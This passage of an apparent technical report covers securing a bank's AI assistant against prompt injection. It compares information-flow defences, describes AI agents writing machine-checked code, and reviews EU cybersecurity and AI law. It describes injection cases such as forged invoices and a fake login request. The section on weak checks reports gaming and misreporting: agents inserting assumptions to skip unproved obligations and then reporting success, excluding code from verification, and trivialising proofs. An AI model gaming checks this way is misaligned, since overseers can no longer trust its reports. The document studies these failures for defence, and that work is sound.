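In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent redacts one file, merges it with another and emails the result to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. The second file, which the agent does not redact, has a 20% chance of containing sensitive data. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018, or 27.2%. But the redaction tool might fail only on sensitive files, and only when the second file is harmless. The chance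 is then 0.1 + 0.2, or 30%. A bank that blocks anything at or above 30% would allow the email under the first calculation and block it under the second. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the worst case, which they estimate with an approximation that never underestimates it. The approximation took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for two sets of recorded agent runs.

The method assumes that attackers cannot change how often the tools fail. This is hard to accept when strangers write the text, because an attacker who finds a phrase the classifier misses can use it every time. The upper limit also rises towards 100% in long runs that combine many files. The method seems best suited to accidental leaks from documents that the bank or its customers wrote.

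### Four properties that depend on context

Siu and colleagues set a much broader goal. They call an action secure if it meets four conditions: the agent is pursuing a permitted task (task alignment), the action serves that task (action alignment), the instruction comes from an authorised source (source authorisation), and data flows only where permissions allow (data isolation).

Their definition requires an indirect prompt injection to violate both source authorisation and action alignment. A recipe website might contain an instruction for a cooking assistant to bake at a certain temperature. The website is an unauthorised source, but baking serves the user's task, so the instruction is not an attack. An email containing an instruction to send out all customer data is an attack because it fails both tests. The labels in CaMeL or LLMbda cannot distinguish these two cases.

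The definition mishandles a case closer to the bank's. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe page that tells the assistant to pay with a particular card, and they call this a violation even though the purchase serves the user's task. But their formula accepts the payment. It allows an unauthorised source whenever the action serves the task, and it separately requires every action to serve the task, so the source test can never fail by itself. R1 would forbid the equivalent choice of payee, because it depends on where the account number came from and not on a judgement of whether the payment is helpful.

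### Guarantees, assumptions and costs

| Approach | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Tool calls must pass policy checks on tagged values; no proof that the tags are complete | The tags catch every influence, and the policies are right | From 32 or 34 of 48 banking runs to 18 |
| FIDES | Noninterference for one fixed loop, with weaker protection for secrets | Labels and policies are right | Not part of the tests by Garby and colleagues |
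| LLMbda | Noninterference for every program, except through endorsement or failed runs | Tools have the right labels and checks, and endorsements are sensible | Little measurable cost, under looser policies than CaMeL's |
| ELBA | Any property that the type system enforces | All the software is in one typed language, and its libraries are sound | From 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks to 8 |
| Revoking tools (Dongol) | An injection leaks nothing that the task itself could not | One call per injection, and every call goes through the monitoring software | Not measured; the agent loses the revoked tools |
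| Probabilistic limits (Solko-Breslin and colleagues) | An upper limit on the chance of a violation | Attackers cannot change error rates | Not measured; 98 to 100% of blocked actions in recorded runs exceeded the risk limit |
| Four properties (Siu and colleagues) | A definition of security, without an enforcement method | Something can judge purposes and trace instructions | Not measured |

Better models would probably complete more tasks under all these systems, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids. The number of tasks left incomplete therefore depends heavily on how strict the policy is. A monitor that refuses everything satisfies most of these definitions, so a bank should always ask for the completion rate as well as the proof.

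### Someone has to write the policies

A theorem about labels does not help if the policy is wrong, as Randori's own rules show. Immediate transfers need a trusted payee but not a trusted amount, while scheduled payments need a trusted amount but not a trusted payee. The payee of a payment scheduled for tomorrow could therefore come from an untrusted invoice, and every theorem would still hold. Garby and colleagues simplified the rules deliberately for a proof of concept, but a busy bank could write the same rules by mistake. This is a good reason for R3, which needs only one rule because it sends every kind of transfer through one check.

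Writing the rules is at least a limited task, because each rule belongs to a tool and applies to every request that uses it. AgentDojo's bank has 11 tools, and writing 11 rules is much easier than predicting every sentence that might fool a model. The task is far harder for agents that write and run their own scripts because, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can model those scripts in advance.

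### Customers may approve anything

When a policy blocks a legitimate payment, the bank can ask the customer to approve it. If the bank had asked every time CaMeL refused, customers would have faced a question in nearly half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete, which is frequent enough to cause the careless approvals described earlier. The tests of Randori do not measure this risk, because the model wrote the endorsements and no customers took part.

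The bank can ask the customer less often. It doesn't need to ask about the account number when the payment goes to a payee the customer has named and saved, or to ask about actions that only read data. It still needs to ask about new account numbers and amounts taken from documents, where the customer has a real decision to make. Even then, the proof shows only that the customer approved those exact values, not that the customer looked at them.

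### False text that breaks no rule

In both successful attacks on Randori, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The model had endorsed the file's details in advance because the task depended on them. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but could not do the task. The CaMeL paper describes the same case and places it outside its threat model. Since the user has asked the agent to trust the document, no data-flow rule can distinguish the genuine version from the forged one.

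False text can also do harm without reaching a tool. In the Blue41 case, the attacker wanted the assistant to show the customer a fake login request, and a rule about transfers would not have stopped that. The bank could also treat the screen as a protected output and display each sender's text in a separate box labelled with the sender's name, although some customers would still believe the text.

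To detect a forged invoice, the bank needs evidence from outside the document. It can check who owns the account and whether the customer has paid it before. If the plumber's account number has changed since the last payment, a call to the plumber would help more than another approval screen.

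## AI systems that write code and prove it correct

R3 sends every transfer through one small authorisation program, and the bank wants a proof that this program is correct. A few years ago, it would have had to hire scarce specialists for months to produce one. AI agents can now write a program together with a machine-checked proof that it meets a specification, which researchers call verified code generation or "vericoding". Proofs now cost much less, but the bank still has to write the right specification and stop the agent from weakening it.

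### How an agent finds a proof

The agent starts from a specification, writes a program and a proof, and runs the checker, which reports the steps that fail. The agent revises its work until the checker accepts everything or the budget runs out. For the bank's daily limit, the agent might first write the test *spent + m ≤ limit*. Verus would report that the sum could overflow, and the agent could replace the test with *m ≤ limit − spent*.

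*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) describes a simple version of this loop called Aria. It gives Claude Code one lemma (a theorem that other proofs rely on) at a time and lets the agent choose its approach. If the proof assistant rejects the attempt, Aria gives the agent the failing step, the error message and the statement it still has to prove. The agent gets up to 30 attempts.

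The bank does not need to trust the agent, because a proof assistant's small core, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof against the rules of logic, regardless of who wrote it. A mistaken proof fails this check and wastes only computing time, whereas in other uses a language model's confident mistakes are dangerous because someone has to decide whether to believe them. Even a malicious agent cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a bug. Verus and SPARK rely on solvers, which are much larger programs than a kernel, so the bank has to trust more code when it uses them.

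But the kernel checks only that a proof establishes the theorem it is given. An agent that can edit the theorem can replace it with an easier one, add an assumption that makes the proof trivial, or prove a statement about one program while the bank runs another. Aria therefore rejects any attempt that alters or drops a lemma, adds an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) or uses a command that skips part of a proof.

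### Results from September 2025 to October 2026

In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues released the Vericoding benchmark, in which a model is given a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Part of the difference is probably because Lean leaves more of the proof for the model to write.

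Three months later, *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 on 849 proof tasks from eight real systems written in Rust. The best combination of model and agent software completed over 80% of the tasks, taking 7.2 minutes per task on average. Earlier researchers using GPT-4o had managed 20% or less on three systems of this kind. Memorisation cannot explain the whole result, because the success rate was 83% on one of the eight systems, an operating system that was not yet public. The models also completed 33 proofs that the operating system's developers had not finished. However, people had already written the code, the specifications and the statements of the helper lemmas.

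The original proof of seL4 took people years. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (July 2026), He, Li and colleagues split existing seL4 proofs into single steps and trained small language models to suggest the next one. Their software tries each suggestion in Isabelle, repairs some of those that fail, drops any branch for which it finds a counterexample, and continues from the most promising point. It proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a test set taken from seL4. An earlier project that also trained small models had proved 88 of 1,077, or about 8%.

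He and colleagues also gave one seL4 theorem to two large general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The human proof has three steps, but both models failed, partly because they cited lemmas that do not exist. The test covered only this theorem, and the models reasoned for only about a minute. In results published the same month, Aria used the newer Claude Opus 4.7 to prove all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs whose parts run simultaneously and share memory. It also proved all 217 lemmas in a safety proof for parts of Rust's standard library. Human proofs of these lemmas were already public, so the model may have seen them in training.

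*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) sets a harder task. An agent receives the interfaces and specifications of a whole software repository and has 90 minutes to write the code in Lean and prove that it meets every specification. The 43 repositories contain 2,705 specifications in total. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting fully solved 27 repositories, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 2. The Claude models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have narrowed the gap. GPT-5.5's total cost comes to about $106 per repository solved.

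GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications, but those it missed tended to be the ones that matter most for a bank. One repository contains a smart contract, a program that holds money on a blockchain. Every agent proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications, which concern a single call to the contract, and failed the other six, which concern all possible states or sequences of events. R3 also covers every sequence of events, so its proof needs an invariant. GPT-5.5 did find an invariant for another contract in the benchmark, so agents can sometimes produce such proofs.

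The benchmarks are going out of date quickly. When VERINA, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean, came out in 2025, the best model proved 4.9% of them at the first attempt. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, October 2026) reports that EasyProver proved or disproved the statement in all 189 tasks. EasyProver runs Anthropic's Fable 5 as many cooperating agents, using more than 300 for the hardest proofs.

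Ganguly and colleagues then generated new statements about Rust programs translated into Lean. Proofs of these statements have to deal with overflow, failed operations and changes to memory, as proofs about real software do. EasyProver proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 (52.7%), with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. That figure is from October 2026 and may become outdated, given how the older benchmarks fared.

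### Security software written by agents

Benchmarks give little evidence of what happens when an engineer uses this method to build security software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, July 2026) describes the closest case. Tobias Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write cryptographic algorithms, several network protocols and a messaging client that runs without an ordinary operating system. The agents used GPT-5.5 at first and later Claude Opus 4.8. Philipp set the direction, chose between options the agents proposed and reviewed the results, but wrote none of the code or proofs.

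The software is written in Ada, mostly in its SPARK subset, and SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved 49,280 proof obligations. Those proofs establish very different things for different parts of the software.

| Software | Lines of code | What the proofs establish | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | 33,100 | Hash functions, the AES cipher and X25519 key agreement compute the specified results; the rest has no run-time errors | 34,820 |
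| IKEv2, a protocol for private networks | 6,700 | No run-time errors | 2,039 |
| TLS 1.3 and the messaging client | 15,000 | No run-time errors | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | 17,300 | Parsers follow the specified formats; the rest has no run-time errors | 2,696 |
| SSH, a protocol for remote logins | 3,800 | No run-time errors | 1,190 |
| Hash map, a data structure | 1,800 | It behaves as specified | 5,039 |

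A program without run-time errors never overflows, reads outside a list or uses a value that nobody has set. This rules out many of the flaws that attackers exploit, but the program can still do the wrong thing, such as approving every transfer. None of the post-quantum algorithms has a proof that it computes the right result, and none of the protocols has a proof of security. Excluding the hash map, which a person wrote, the agents' code accounts for 44,241 of the proof obligations.

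Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than comparable verification by hand. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write FrodoKEM, a post-quantum algorithm, and prove that it had no run-time errors. Supervising the agents took Philipp about six hours, a factor of 40. The factor falls to about 20 if the time spent on review and on the agents' written instructions is included. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative. It is based on one algorithm and one junior developer, and it does not measure the effort of proving that an algorithm computes the right result. Even a much smaller saving would change which software a company could practically verify.

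### Defects that the proofs missed

SSH derives each encryption key by hashing four values in a fixed order. The agent swapped the second and third. GNATprove accepted the code because no specification covered the order. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, succeeded because it does not depend on those keys, but the first encrypted message failed.

Two programs with the same mistake would have communicated without trouble, so the test caught it only because other people had written OpenSSH. F*'s *A Verified TLS-1.3 Client and Server* describes another project in which agents wrote protocol software, in F*, a language built for verification. The agents also proved that, under the specification, a client and server that agree on the messages they exchanged also agree on the key. This is a useful check, but a similar theorem about SSH would not have revealed the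 swapped values, because both sides would have computed the same wrong key.

FrodoKEM comes in several sizes. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The proofs covered run-time errors, so they did not reveal the mistake. The code also passed the published test cases for the smallest size, but the test cases for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

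The proofs also do not cover timing. Philipp used two measurement tools to look for operations whose duration depends on a secret, and made the agents treat a bad result as a failure. These measurements can catch a leak but cannot prove there is none.

When agents write their own tests, they can repeat the misunderstandings in their code. Philipp did not separately audit these tests, and relied on independent software to catch mistakes shared by the code and the tests. One proposed improvement is to have several agents independently implement the same standard and compare their programs. Another is to add a protocol analyser such as Tamarin to the loop, so that the agents also have to satisfy secrecy and authentication goals.

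### How agents get around weak checks

While working on ML-KEM, another post-quantum algorithm, the agent could not prove some obligations. It inserted commands telling GNATprove to assume the missing facts, and reported success. Philipp noticed this during review and forbade it. The agent later began excluding pieces of code from verification. A simple automatic ban would not work because networking code legitimately needs the exclusion, so a person has to review each use.

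Ye, Lou and colleagues found a subtler trick while developing Vero. The task was to write a function that finds the path with the lowest total weight through a network, and to prove that no other path has a lower total. For the proof, the agent defined the function as "whatever answer the specification accepts", which made the proof trivial. It also attached an ordinary path-finding algorithm for the computer to run. That algorithm gave the same answers as the reference program on 20,440 generated networks, so testing would not have revealed the problem either. The algorithm may well have been correct, but the proof did not cover it. Vero's grader now rejects the feature that made this possible.

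The grader has other defences that a bank could copy. It inserts only the parts that the agent was allowed to write into a fresh copy of the repository, which undoes any change to a specification. It also checks the axioms behind each proof and rejects the proof if any of them are not on an approved list.

Training a model to satisfy a verifier can encourage it to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever a verifier accepted its programs. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model was partly exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its answers, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two runs differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the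 first increase came from exploiting weak specifications.

### Specifications that are wrong

An honest agent can still produce a useless proof if the specification is faulty, and such faults are common. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) examined CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems with human-written formal specifications. They judged 80 of the specifications faulty, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 still proved programs correct for 34, 33 and 24 of the problems with faulty specifications, respectively.

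In 15 cases, the specification used "and" where it needed "if". For the bank, this mistake would turn "if the amount is positive, the new total is within the limit" into "the amount is positive and the new total is within the limit". No program can satisfy the second version when a customer enters −50, because the program cannot make that amount positive.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the bank wants to state that every transfer has the customer's approval:

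> If transfer(n, p, m) occurs, there is a record r such that the customer approved r and r = (n, p, m).

A tired engineer, or an agent, writes this instead:

> If transfer(n, p, m) occurs, there is a record r such that, if the customer approved r, then r = (n, p, m).

Choosing r to be (n, p, m) itself proves the second version, because the last part is then true whether or not the customer approved anything. Every program therefore satisfies this specification, including one that sends every customer's money to a fraudster. An agent would find the proof at once, and the kernel would correctly accept it.

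Impossible specifications are easier to detect than worthless ones, because an agent gets stuck on them. While preparing Vero, Ye, Lou and colleagues let agents submit machine-checked proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, that several contradicted each other or that the reference program violated one. These proofs exposed 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the repositories. In software that checks certificates, one specification required a function to accept the character "=" as padding, while another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the character table, a range that includes "=". GPT-5.5 proved that the two specifications conflict, which human reviewers had missed.

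This audit cannot detect a specification that requires too little. A better test is to try the specification on a program known to be bad. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications for 500 real issues in Python projects and required the verifier to reject the original faulty code. They also looked for small deliberate changes to the corrected code that still passed. The bank could keep a payment program that never requests approval and try to verify it against each new version of R3. If R3 were the worthless specification above, the program would pass, and the engineers would know that the specification was too weak.

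Specifications also leave out requirements that people take for granted, such as speed. One Vero repository assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference program uses a fast algorithm that is hard to reason about. Three of the four agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment, which made the proof much easier. The new program meets every specification, but with 20 workers and 20 jobs it would have to try more than two quintillion assignments. A bank that cares about availability would have to specify a time limit too.

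### From writing proofs to writing specifications

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Ma and colleagues measured how much this matters using Claude Opus 4.8. The model resolved 85.0% of the 500 issues without help and 95.1% when given a correct formal specification. When it had to write its own specification and verify its code against that, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and the usual fault was that they left part of the required behaviour unconstrained.

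Replacing verification with tests would not solve the problem, because about a quarter of the corrections that passed every hidden test in the same study were still flawed.

Philipp describes the engineer's new role as designing specifications and checks, and judging what a machine cannot decide. Reviewing a specification may take considerable effort, since the average proof task in the systems that Yang and colleagues studied came with 496 lines of specification. Standards bodies could help by publishing formal specifications alongside the prose, as Philipp suggests. With such a specification for SSH, the swapped values would have caused a proof to fail.

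The bank has an easier job than someone verifying a whole operating system, because R3 takes only a few lines to write as a formula. An agent can draft the formula, but a person who understands payments should read it and ask about awkward cases such as retries, refunds and negative amounts. The bank should then lock the file so that the agent writing the code cannot change the formula.

### The case against using language models for security code

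In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025), the legal scholar Kaspar Rosager Ludvigsen objects to having language models build security infrastructure. Ludvigsen argues that these models produce statistically likely output, which can be no better than their data and design, whereas secure systems need rigorous principles and discipline. Ludvigsen finds that using the models conflicts with much good security practice and can breach legal duties. Symbolic AI, which follows programmed rules and gives predictable results, would avoid most of these weaknesses, although both kinds have trouble with traceability (a record of how a result came about). The proposed remedies include putting other systems around the model and, in some situations, not using one.

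Part of this argument is out of date. Ludvigsen cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that found GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, useful only for simple programs. The agents in Vero and in Philipp's project do far more than write simple programs.

Machine checking also addresses the concern about unpredictability, at least for correctly specified properties. Ludvigsen proposes putting symbolic AI around a language model as one remedy, and a proof checker is close to what Ludvigsen means by symbolic AI. The model can behave erratically while searching for a proof, because a predictable program accepts or rejects the result.

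A proof solves only part of the traceability problem. It connects the code to the specification but does not record why the bank wanted that specification or who approved it. The bank has to keep that record itself, starting with the justification written beside each requirement.

A proof also does not secure the environment where the agent works. Ludvigsen worries about companies feeding trade secrets to AI models, and an agent that writes a bank's payment software has to read much of that software. The agent may also install something harmful. Tan reports that in March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to AI models. Several companies were infected when their AI coding assistants, which had permission to install software, downloaded the compromised version. An agent could therefore write a correct authorisation program with a valid proof on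 a machine that an attacker controls, and the attacker could replace the program before the bank installs it. To guard against this, the bank can check the proof and build the final program on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach.

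## European law: security as a condition of sale

So far, the bank has written requirements and looked for proofs by choice. In the European Union, part of that work is becoming a legal duty. The Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition of selling software and connected devices. The AI Act adds security duties for some AI systems and for the largest models, and a new Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective software. None of these laws requires formal verification, but they make companies consider attackers before a product goes on sale and keep written evidence that they did so.

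### Risk assessment from the planning stage

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply commercially on the EU market. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and use the result during planning, design, development, production, delivery and maintenance. A company that first considers security just before launch therefore cannot meet this duty, even if the product passes its tests.

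The assessment must cover what the product is for, how people can be expected to use it, where it will run and what needs protecting. A threat model covers much the same points. The manufacturer must also record how the product meets each of the act's security requirements, or justify why a requirement does not apply.

The bank's app probably counts as a product. Customers download it for free, but software can still be commercial if the company uses it as a platform to make money from other services. Software on the bank's servers counts too if the bank developed it, or had it developed, and the app needs it to perform one of its functions. The assistant meets both conditions.

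The act may not cover a language model that the bank rents from an outside company, because it leaves out cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The bank's risk assessment would still have to cover what the rented model could make the app do. If the assistant existed only on the bank's website, the act might not apply. The bank would still have to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has required financial companies to manage and test the security of their computer systems since January 2025.

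### Thirteen requirements

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act first requires products to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity based on the risks. It then lists thirteen more specific requirements, which apply where the risk assessment makes them relevant. Eight of them directly concern the bank's assistant.

| Requirement | Possible meaning for the assistant |
|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at launch | The bank fixes the injection flaws its testers found |
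| Secure settings by default | The transfer tool is off until the customer turns it on |
| Protection from unauthorised access | Every transfer passes one authorisation check (R3) |
| Confidentiality of data | One customer's data does not reach another (R2) |
| Integrity of data and commands | Untrusted text does not choose the payee or amount (R1) |
| Limited attack surface | The assistant has only the tools it needs |
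| Reduced impact of incidents | A daily limit caps what a thief can take |
| Records of relevant activity | The bank logs each authorisation and transfer |

The other five concern security updates, collecting no more data than necessary, availability, avoiding harm to other devices and networks, and letting users delete their data.

The integrity requirement closely resembles R1. It protects data and commands from any manipulation "not authorised by the user", such as an invoice redirecting a transfer. R1 is narrower, which makes it easier to check.

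The ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities more plausibly applies to the product as a whole than to the language model alone. If the model's weakness to prompt injection were enough to breach the ban, nobody could lawfully sell an assistant that reads strangers' text. When the authorisation check stops every transfer that the customer has not approved, an attacker can still mislead the model but cannot use it to steal money. On this reading, a bank that meets R3 has a good defence, while a bank that connects the model directly to the transfer tool has a serious legal problem.

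Annex I also sets out eight duties for handling vulnerabilities. Manufacturers must keep a machine-readable list of the product's main software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay, test regularly, and publish information about the flaws they have fixed. They must do this for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

### Showing that a product complies

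Before sale, the manufacturer must prepare technical documentation. It includes the product's architecture, the risk assessment, the standards or other solutions the manufacturer applied, and test reports. The manufacturer must keep it for at least ten years.

The next step is a conformity assessment, in which someone determines whether the product meets the requirements. For most products, the manufacturer can do this alone. The act has stricter rules for listed products:

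- For "important" products of class I, such as browsers, password managers and operating systems, manufacturers can assess themselves only if they have fully applied recognised standards or an equivalent.
- For class II, such as firewalls, they need an outside assessor or a European security certificate.
- For "critical" products, such as smartcards, the European Commission can make a certificate compulsory.

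Class I includes general-purpose virtual assistants for the smart home. An assistant in a banking app is not on any of the lists, even though it can do more financial damage than one that controls lights. The bank can therefore assess its own app, sign a declaration of conformity and display the CE marking (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) on a website.

Anderson complained that the Common Criteria let vendors shop around for a lenient evaluator. The Cyber Resilience Act keeps part of that problem, since manufacturers choose their assessor and assessors can compete for their business by being lenient. But when manufacturers apply for an examination of a product's design, they must declare that they have not made the same application to another assessor, and assessors must tell each other about the certificates they refuse.

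For self-assessed products, the main deterrent is inspection afterwards. National authorities can demand the documentation, and they run coordinated checks in which inspectors may buy products under a false identity. Breaching the security requirements or the manufacturer's main duties can cost up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities misleading information can cost up to €5 million or 1%.

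### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). These duties also cover products that were already on sale.

If criminals start using the payment-description trick that Blue41 demonstrated, the bank must send an early warning to the national cyber incident team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning about it. The bank has 72 hours to describe the flaw and any countermeasures, and must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also inform the affected customers. Blue41's test would not have triggered these duties, because they apply to vulnerabilities that malicious actors have exploited, but the bank could have reported it voluntarily.

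The other requirements apply to a product launched before 11 December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. Adding an assistant that can move money would probably count as a substantial modification. A bank that launches its assistant earlier could avoid the requirements, though perhaps not for long, because companies change AI products frequently.

### Is the assistant high-risk?

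The AI Act of 2024 places its main security duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first contains products, or safety components of products, that other EU laws already require an outside body to assess. The second contains systems intended for uses listed in the act's Annex III, which covers eight areas including biometrics, education, employment and access to essential services. The list of uses is exhaustive, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

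For a bank, the closest entry is evaluating people's creditworthiness. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft guidelines, notes that this entry has an exception for fraud detection. Paying invoices and answering questions about a balance are not on the list. The bank's assistant is therefore probably not high-risk, although a successful attack on it could empty an account. The list is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and theft from a bank account is not clearly a threat to any of them.

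The assistant would be high-risk if the bank wanted it to decide which customers can have an overdraft. Having an employee confirm each decision would not by itself change the classification, because the European Commission bases it on the system's intended purpose. Dividing the work among several agents would not change it either, because the Commission treats linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose together as one system. Systems that perform only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt, unless they profile people. An assistant that evaluated only companies' credit, using company data, would not be high-risk.

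These guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission has promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software.

### What Article 15 requires

High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. They must also withstand unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks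 and model flaws.

This list omits prompt injection, but the general duty covers at least the indirect kind. The sender of a malicious invoice is an unauthorised third party trying to alter what the assistant does. A customer who types an injection is harder to classify, because the bank has authorised that person to use the assistant.

The general duty has the same weakness as the requirement the bank rejected earlier, "the assistant shall resist prompt injection". It gives some idea of who the attacker is but does not define failure. A provider that wants to show compliance has to write a narrower requirement, such as R1, and explain why it is enough for the risks involved.

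### The largest models

The bank's supplier may have duties even if the bank's assistant is not high-risk. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The provider must evaluate the model (including with documented adversarial tests), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

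This last duty mainly concerns threats such as theft of the model's weights, and it would not stop an invoice from misleading the bank's assistant. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

### A delay of sixteen months

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which entered into force six days before that deadline, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in products that other EU laws regulate, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The lawmakers said that the technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

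A high-risk system already in use before the new date can generally stay on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Suppliers can also sell new copies of the same type and model. This gives them a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone, which a security law should not encourage. But a bank that wants to use better language models in its assistant will find it difficult to avoid significant changes for long.

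### Where the two acts meet

A lending assistant in the bank's app could fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, the bank does not have to prove the product's security twice. The product is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the bank's procedures meet the requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Digital Omnibus on AI has copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

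The shortcut mainly reduces the bank's paperwork, since one set of technical documentation and one declaration can serve both acts. The bank still has to deal with attacks such as data poisoning, because otherwise its declaration could not demonstrate the protection that Article 15 requires. It also has to meet the rules on accuracy and robustness separately.

The conformity assessment generally follows the AI Act's procedure. But if that procedure lets the provider assess itself and the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessor for an important or critical product, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure applies to the cybersecurity requirements.

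### The draft standard, step by step

Neither act sets out in detail how to secure an AI system. That detail is meant to come from harmonised standards, which are European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers, but companies may choose to comply in another way.

The draft standard prEN 18282 covers Article 15's cybersecurity requirements and is the source of several definitions used at the start of this report. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, wrote it for high-risk systems but allow its use for other systems, so the bank could follow it voluntarily for the ordinary assistant.

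The bank would first describe the system's **circumstances**: what the assistant is for, where it runs and which assets need protection. The assets include the transfer tool, customers' records and the system prompt. An important circumstance is that strangers can supply text the assistant reads.

Next, it would identify **vulnerabilities** specific to AI, above all the model's inability to separate instructions from data. The **threats** are the ways someone might exploit this, including indirect prompt injection, which the draft defines.

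To determine the **risks**, the bank would combine the probability of each attack with the damage it could do, and decide which risks it can accept. The draft allows the bank to estimate probability in words as well as numbers.

The **measures** come in five types for each kind of attack listed in Article 15. For an injected invoice, the bank might choose these:

| Type of measure | Example at the bank |
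|---|---|
| Prevent | The model plans the payment before any model reads the invoice |
| Detect | Software flags transfer requests that do not match the customer's request |
| Respond | The bank suspends the transfer tool for the affected account |
| Resolve | Engineers close the route that the attacker used |
| Control | The authorisation check refuses any transfer the customer has not approved |

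CEN and CENELEC use "control" to mean a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of an attack, which describes R3 well. This type of measure is the most important for the bank because it still works after the others have failed.

For **testing**, the draft's table of contents lists tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests, attempts to exploit the model or algorithm, and combined exercises in which testers act as attackers. It also has headings for acceptance criteria, assumptions about what the attacker knows, and events that call for testing. For example, the bank would probably want to retest whenever it changes the language model.

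Finally, the **documentation** records the result of every earlier step and includes instructions for users. A reviewer should then be able to trace the authorisation check back to the threat that justified it.

The draft's chapter on measures has a separate section on threats to generative AI, which includes language models. That section is only about a page long, compared with about two pages for data poisoning, although prompt injection is the more pressing problem for a bank. The draft does not cover conventional security, so the bank would need other standards to secure the servers that run its authorisation program.

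The draft does not yet have legal effect. On 7 May 2026, CEN and CENELEC submitted it to their members for comment. Its catalogue entry in June listed it as unpublished and not harmonised, with publication due on 12 January 2027. Even a published standard creates no presumption of compliance until the EU cites it in the Official Journal.

### Does any of this require proof?

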